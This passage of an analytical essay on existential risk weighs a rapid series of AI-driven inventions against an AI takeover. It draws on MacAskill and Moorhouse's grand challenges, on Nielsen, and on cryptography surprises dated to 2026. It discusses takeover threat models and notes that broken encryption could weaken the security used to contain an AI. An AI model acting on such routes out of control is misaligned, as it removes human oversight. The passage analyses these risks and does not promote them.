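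The unforeseen category also shrinks whenever somebody names a new danger. In 2020 almost nobody had foreseen the danger from mirror bacteria, so it would have belonged to Ord's unforeseen risks. Since scientists published their warning in 2024, forecasters can list it under engineered germs. Moving it changes both estimates even if the danger stays the same. A similar table made in 1900 would have needed a very large number under "unforeseen" to be right, because that category would have had to cover nuclear weapons, engineered germs and AI.

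## Would an intelligence explosion bring a series of shocks?

Machines that could do research would invent things, and many of their inventions would surprise people. Someone who fears a singularity and someone who fears a run of unforeseen shocks might therefore be worried about the same process, in which an event that people can name in advance sets off a series of unforeseen ones. Forecasters who give separate figures for AI and for unforeseen inventions treat the two dangers as if they had different causes.

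The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse defend roughly this view in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They think that even if engineers gave superintelligent machines the right goals, people would face a rapid succession of hard-to-reverse decisions, some of them about technologies nobody has yet imagined. They therefore reject the common belief that the outcome depends only on whether engineers get those goals right. According to that belief, people will either lose control for good or have a machine that can solve every other problem.

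### A century of inventions in a decade

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" presents a thought experiment in which everything people discovered between 1925 and 2025 arrives in the ten years after 1925. Astronauts would walk on the moon in mid-1929, and the first atomic test would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have chosen a quite different and far riskier course.

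People and their institutions would not have sped up much. If they had also thought, argued and voted ten times as fast, only the dates would have changed. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the century at its normal pace while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. The ozone treaty, for example, came 13 years after the first warning. If diplomats still needed 13 years while technology moved ten times as fast, 130 years' worth of technological change would go by before they signed.

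MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI will probably cause a decade like this, starting soon after AI systems can together match the world's human researchers, unless countries agree to slow down. They begin with a standard model of how research improves technology:

growth rate of A = a·S^λ/A^β

Here A is the level of technology, S is research effort and a is a constant. They set λ at 0.75, because researchers working at the same time sometimes duplicate one another's work, and β at 2.4, because people make the easy discoveries first. Technology improves at a steady rate only if S^λ rises as fast as A^β. If research effort grows by 4% a year, roughly its average over the past century, technology improves by 0.75 × 4%/2.4, or 1.25% a year.

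For progress to go ten times as fast, research effort has to jump about 21.5-fold at the start, because 21.5^0.75 is about 10. It then has to grow by 40% a year, because discoveries keep getting harder, for a total increase of about 620-fold over ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to supply far more than that. They estimated in 2025 that AI was becoming about ten times as efficient each year and that the computing power available to run it was growing 2.5-fold, so the number of AI workers of a given ability could grow about 25-fold a year. In their conservative scenario the number grows fivefold a year, which still comes to nearly ten-million-fold over a decade.

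### The challenges beyond takeover

MacAskill and Moorhouse call the resulting decisions "grand challenges" and list ten kinds.

| Challenge | Example |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | Machines with the wrong goals take control from people |
| Destructive technologies | Engineered germs, or swarms of armed drones the size of beetles |
| Concentrated power | A dictator replaces soldiers and officials with loyal machines |
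| Locked-in values | A regime keeps copying the same loyal AI, so its supporters never change their minds |
| AI agents and digital minds | Companies create vast numbers of AIs without knowing whether they can suffer |
| Space | One country claims most of the solar system's resources first |
| Competition | The most reckless companies and states grow fastest |
| Damage to public reasoning | Anyone can commission expert arguments for any falsehood |
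| Abundance | Most of the new wealth never reaches ordinary people |
| Unknown unknowns | None, by definition |

Some of these are potential catastrophes. By the measurements MacAskill and Moorhouse give, one beetle-sized drone for every person on Earth would just about fit inside a large aircraft hangar. But a development doesn't have to threaten catastrophe to count as a grand challenge. The way people handle it only has to change the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth of the difference between extinction and the best possible outcome. A regime that permanently seized 1% of all resources would qualify. A long series of grand challenges could therefore make the world worse than it might have been but still not ruin it.

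The last row, on unknown unknowns, matters most for comparing shocks with a singularity. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that the technologies nobody has imagined "might be most of them", and that new ideas are even harder to predict than new devices. Somebody making a similar list in 1925 could have taken the atomic bomb from H. G. Wells, but would probably not have thought of social media or mirror bacteria. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, people who foresee an intelligence explosion know when to expect surprises but very little about what they will be. Their entry is short, though, and doesn't estimate how dangerous these unknowns might be. Some of their general advice would still help, such as putting responsible people in charge and building AI tools that improve forecasting and negotiation.

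### What a later superintelligence could handle

MacAskill and Moorhouse think some problems can't be left to superintelligence, either because they arrive before it does or because only early action can solve them. But they partly agree with the sceptical view that people should work only on giving AI the right goals and leave everything else to it. If AI will soon discover drugs much faster than people can, there's little point in spending more now on searching for them by hand.

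Their main example of an early problem is people trying to seize power. An AI that tried to take over a country by itself would start with nothing, whereas a general or a company director already has staff, money and authority, so a less capable AI should be enough to help such a person succeed. Nobody could then ask a later superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because whoever had seized power would control it.

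Some solutions are available only before an intelligence explosion. The United States and China might agree now that whichever of them first builds superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits, because each would rather be sure of 20% of the world's power than have a 20% chance of all of it. Once one country has superintelligence, it no longer has a reason to sign. Rules also tend to last, and the Outer Space Treaty has been in force almost unchanged for nearly sixty years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect governments to make major new agreements by about 2027. Governments could use such an agreement to postpone a problem, for example by banning probes to other stars until a superintelligence can advise on how to divide those stars.

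This argument works better for problems on the list than for the unknown unknowns. Nobody can say whether an unimagined invention will arrive before or after a superintelligence that could deal with it. If such inventions arrive evenly throughout the explosion, some will come early, when people have only their existing institutions to handle them.

### Obedient machines and destructive power

Nielsen reached a similar view by a different route. Much of his work from 2011 to 2015 was on AI, but he later came to doubt that this work was wise, which led him to ask whether science and technology create other existential risks. He pictures two rising curves, one for how much good and one for how much harm an ordinary person or small group can do with the technology of the day. Once the harm curve passes some threshold, recipes for ruin become possible, and a small group can cause a global catastrophe.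 Nielsen thinks that superintelligence would make the curve climb more steeply and reach the threshold sooner. He writes that he would probably leave the problem to future generations if superintelligence were not on the horizon.

The kink could occur even if the machine obeyed people. Nielsen argues that people pay too much attention to whether a superintelligence would go rogue and too little to how much power it would give to whoever directs it. An obedient system working for a cult like Aum Shinrikyo could do enormous damage. For the same reason, he doubts that improving human intelligence, which Vinge recommended, would make people safe. It might help them against a rogue machine, but it might also give the worst of them new ways to do harm.

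Whether the machine has an operator matters slightly more than Nielsen says, because nearly all operators want humanity to survive, and a machine's own goals may not include that. A single rogue superintelligence could be fatal, whereas the danger from obedient ones depends on how many people can use them and what those people want. Nielsen's cult couldn't use such a machine if one cautious company controlled the only one, but if a million people had copies, someone would probably try to use one as the cult would.

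### The surprises of 2026

Between September and December 2026, AI produced several surprises in cryptography and computer science. These allow an early test of the view that faster invention brings a series of shocks.

RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make a much larger number. Researchers measure progress by the largest challenge number anyone has factored. An international team factored a 768-bit number in 2009 and, extrapolating from earlier records, expected 1024-bit keys to become about as vulnerable within a decade, according to ScienceBlog's *New record in the area of prime number decomposition*. By 2020 the record had reached only 829 bits, in a computation that used tens of thousands of machines for a few months (Schneier 2020, *RSA-250 Factored*).

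The record then stood until September 2026, when it was broken twice in 16 days. Eric Lu, of the company Cognition, used an AI coding agent to factor an 862-bit number, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor one of 896 bits. Weis's computation took ten days and about 30 years of graphics-processor time, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*. Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on those processors, without any new mathematics.

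How surprising this was depends on which trend it is compared with. Between 2009 and 2020 the record rose by about six bits a year. At that rate it would have reached 896 bits in 2031, so the result came between four and five years early. But on the faster trend the team projected in 2009, it came about 12 years late. Nobody has reported any harm from it, since a challenge number protects no secrets. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, notes that the 2048-bit keys in common use are still out of reach of ordinary computers. Keys of 1024 bits are less safe, and Weis thinks many organizations with large stocks of graphics processors could now break them.

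The October surprise had more theoretical importance but less practical effect. For decades, computer scientists had built results on assumptions about the difficulty of two problems. Finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero takes about n² steps by the obvious method, and finding the shortest route between every pair of n points in a network takes about n³. Most researchers assumed that no method could lower either exponent at all. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995 in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (October 2026), by simplifying and strengthening a proof that an internal Anthropic model had found.

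For a list of a billion numbers, the new exponent saves less than 2% of the steps, even before counting any extra work the new method requires. The list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers for the exponent to halve the steps, far more than the atoms in the observable universe. The discovery harmed nobody, but researchers had to re-examine the many theorems that relied on the old assumptions.

Software flaws affect far more people. Recorded flaws had been increasing for years, so another rise was expected in 2026, but not a doubling. Clubic, a French technology site, reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that the count had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled, to about 1,400.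 The damage may not have doubled, because one flaw in a common program can matter more than hundreds of others, and finding a flaw also lets the software's owner repair it.

The last of these surprises is the most serious and the least understood. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other American agencies announced that recent discoveries affected some of the encryption in use. They said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" but did not name the vulnerable systems (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had independently found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who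 had been briefed, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve encryption was affected (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

Cryptographers had long expected someone to break these methods with quantum computers, and had already designed replacements. Anthropic and OpenAI said the replacements did not share the new weaknesses, so people could use a defence prepared for one danger against another they hadn't foreseen. This is good evidence for preparing in general ways, though it was partly luck that both dangers threatened the same systems.

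In November Anthropic had shown cryptographers a new attack on a family of mathematical problems that several of the replacement standards rely on. The attack would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than attacks that were already impractical, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers. The group recommended continuing with the replacements, while designing systems so that engineers could quickly swap one method for another.

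The visible harm from the December announcement has so far been mostly confusion. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts said there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. But the absence of visible harm is weak evidence that no harm has been done. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* that the NSA warned adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages. If somebody later reads messages collected in 2026, their senders may never find out.

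These cases are evidence that AI can produce surprises in quick succession. They also occurred in fields that need few physical experiments, where MacAskill and Moorhouse expected progress to accelerate first. They are much weaker evidence that such a series would be catastrophic. Mathematical discoveries do harm only when somebody uses them, and in the most serious case the discoverers told the government before they told the public. A series of surprises in biology might be more dangerous.

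### What might spread the shocks out

If physical experiments, regulation and slow adoption hold invention back, people would have more time between shocks, which could determine whether a society survives. In the resilience model, a 20-point shock every two years destroys a society within a decade, while one every four years never takes it below 72 points in that time.

The need for physical experiments is the best reason to expect such delays. Nielsen describes the objection that an army of super-Einsteins might help surprisingly little, because science depends on observations that sometimes take many years. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could plan experiments far more carefully, replace some with simulations and eventually run others with robots. They also point out that average progress could be very fast even if medicine and particle physics stood still.

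By a rough calculation with their model, a century of progress in a decade would take about 620 times as much thinking, or 7,400 times as much if laboratories and other physical inputs make up 30% of research effort and don't grow at all. That is still far below ten million, but it assumes that extra thinking can always make up for missing equipment. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a harsher model in which most experiments must wait for earlier ones, so that progress depends on the logarithm of research effort. A ten-million-fold increase then makes progress only about 13 times as fast as today, and they concede that their case no longer seems clear. AI would reach that level only at the end of the decade, so the average pace would be about seven times today's. That would give about 70 years of progress, or fewer if discoveries also became harder to make. Even 35 years of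 progress in a decade would severely test institutions that needed 13 years to agree on CFCs.

Governments have already shown that they can act quickly against cryptography research. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the NSA had made the AI companies stop their cryptography research and proposed rules for any future work. Soghoian thinks this is unwise and won't work. The companies pointed out that laboratories outside the United States might make the same discoveries without reporting them. A ban can delay shocks from the companies that obey it, but attackers may then be the first to learn of a weakness.

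*AI as Normal Technology* relies on slow adoption, which has a similar drawback. Slow adoption spreads out the shocks that require millions of users, such as job losses or the decline of local newspapers, but defenders often have to wait for everyone else to adopt a technology, while attackers, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, do not. According to DiMolfetta, the NSA warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

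### Whether defence speeds up as much as attack

AI can help defenders as well as attackers, and in December defenders found the weaknesses first. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect a technology explosion to produce protective inventions, and they recommend deploying defences such as germ-killing ultraviolet lamps and systems that detect new diseases early. If a defence arrived as quickly as every new attack, a burst of invention might do little harm.

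Encryption shows why equal speed in the laboratory isn't enough. Suppose a message must stay secret for x years, engineers need y years to replace the encryption, and attackers can break the old method in z years. Some messages will be exposed if x + y is greater than z, an inequality popularised by the cryptographer Michele Mosca. AI can greatly shorten z. It can also shorten y, but only as far as budgets, hardware and human habits allow. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. Even if they finish in six months, medical records that must stay private for ten years are safe only if nobody can break the old encryption for ten and a half years. No invention can shorten x or protect a copy that an attacker already has.

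A company can fix a program on millions of computers within days, but vaccines have to reach billions of people. If attack and defence improved equally, software would therefore be better protected than people.

### Which comes first

If machines permanently take control before most of the new inventions arrive, people won't be the ones dealing with the resulting shocks. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that some challenges will come before a takeover, especially attempts by people to seize power. Early shocks could also make a takeover easier. For example, broken encryption would weaken the computer security that engineers rely on to contain an AI.

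The comparison then depends largely on how long people live with accelerated invention before anyone builds a machine capable of taking over. Let that period last T years, with a yearly risk r that some invention ruins civilization. Let P be the chance that the machine takes over once it exists. Inventions cause the ruin with probability 1 − (1 − r)^T. A takeover causes it with probability P(1 − r)^T, because civilization has to survive the inventions first. The two are equal when

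T = ln(1 + P)/(−ln(1 − r))

| Chance of takeover (P) | Years until the risks are equal, if r is 1% | Years until the risks are equal, if r is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5 | 3.1 |
| 50% | 40 | 13 |

The series is a greater danger than the endpoint only if the period of accelerated invention lasts longer than the table gives. Christiano thinks that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. That period would then last at most a year, and its risk would have to exceed 9% in that year to match even a 10% chance of takeover. People have much more reason to fear the series if they expect AI to spend a decade or more gathering data from the physical world before it could overpower anyone.

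The table leaves out what happens if a superintelligence arrives and doesn't take over. It might protect people from later inventions, which would make the series much less dangerous. But if many people could direct such machines and nobody built adequate defences, the shocks would come faster, with no obvious end, and their total risk could eventually exceed the risk of the avoided takeover. Keeping the machines in a few hands would reduce that danger but make it easier for those few to seize power permanently, which would be a single event that people can already foresee.
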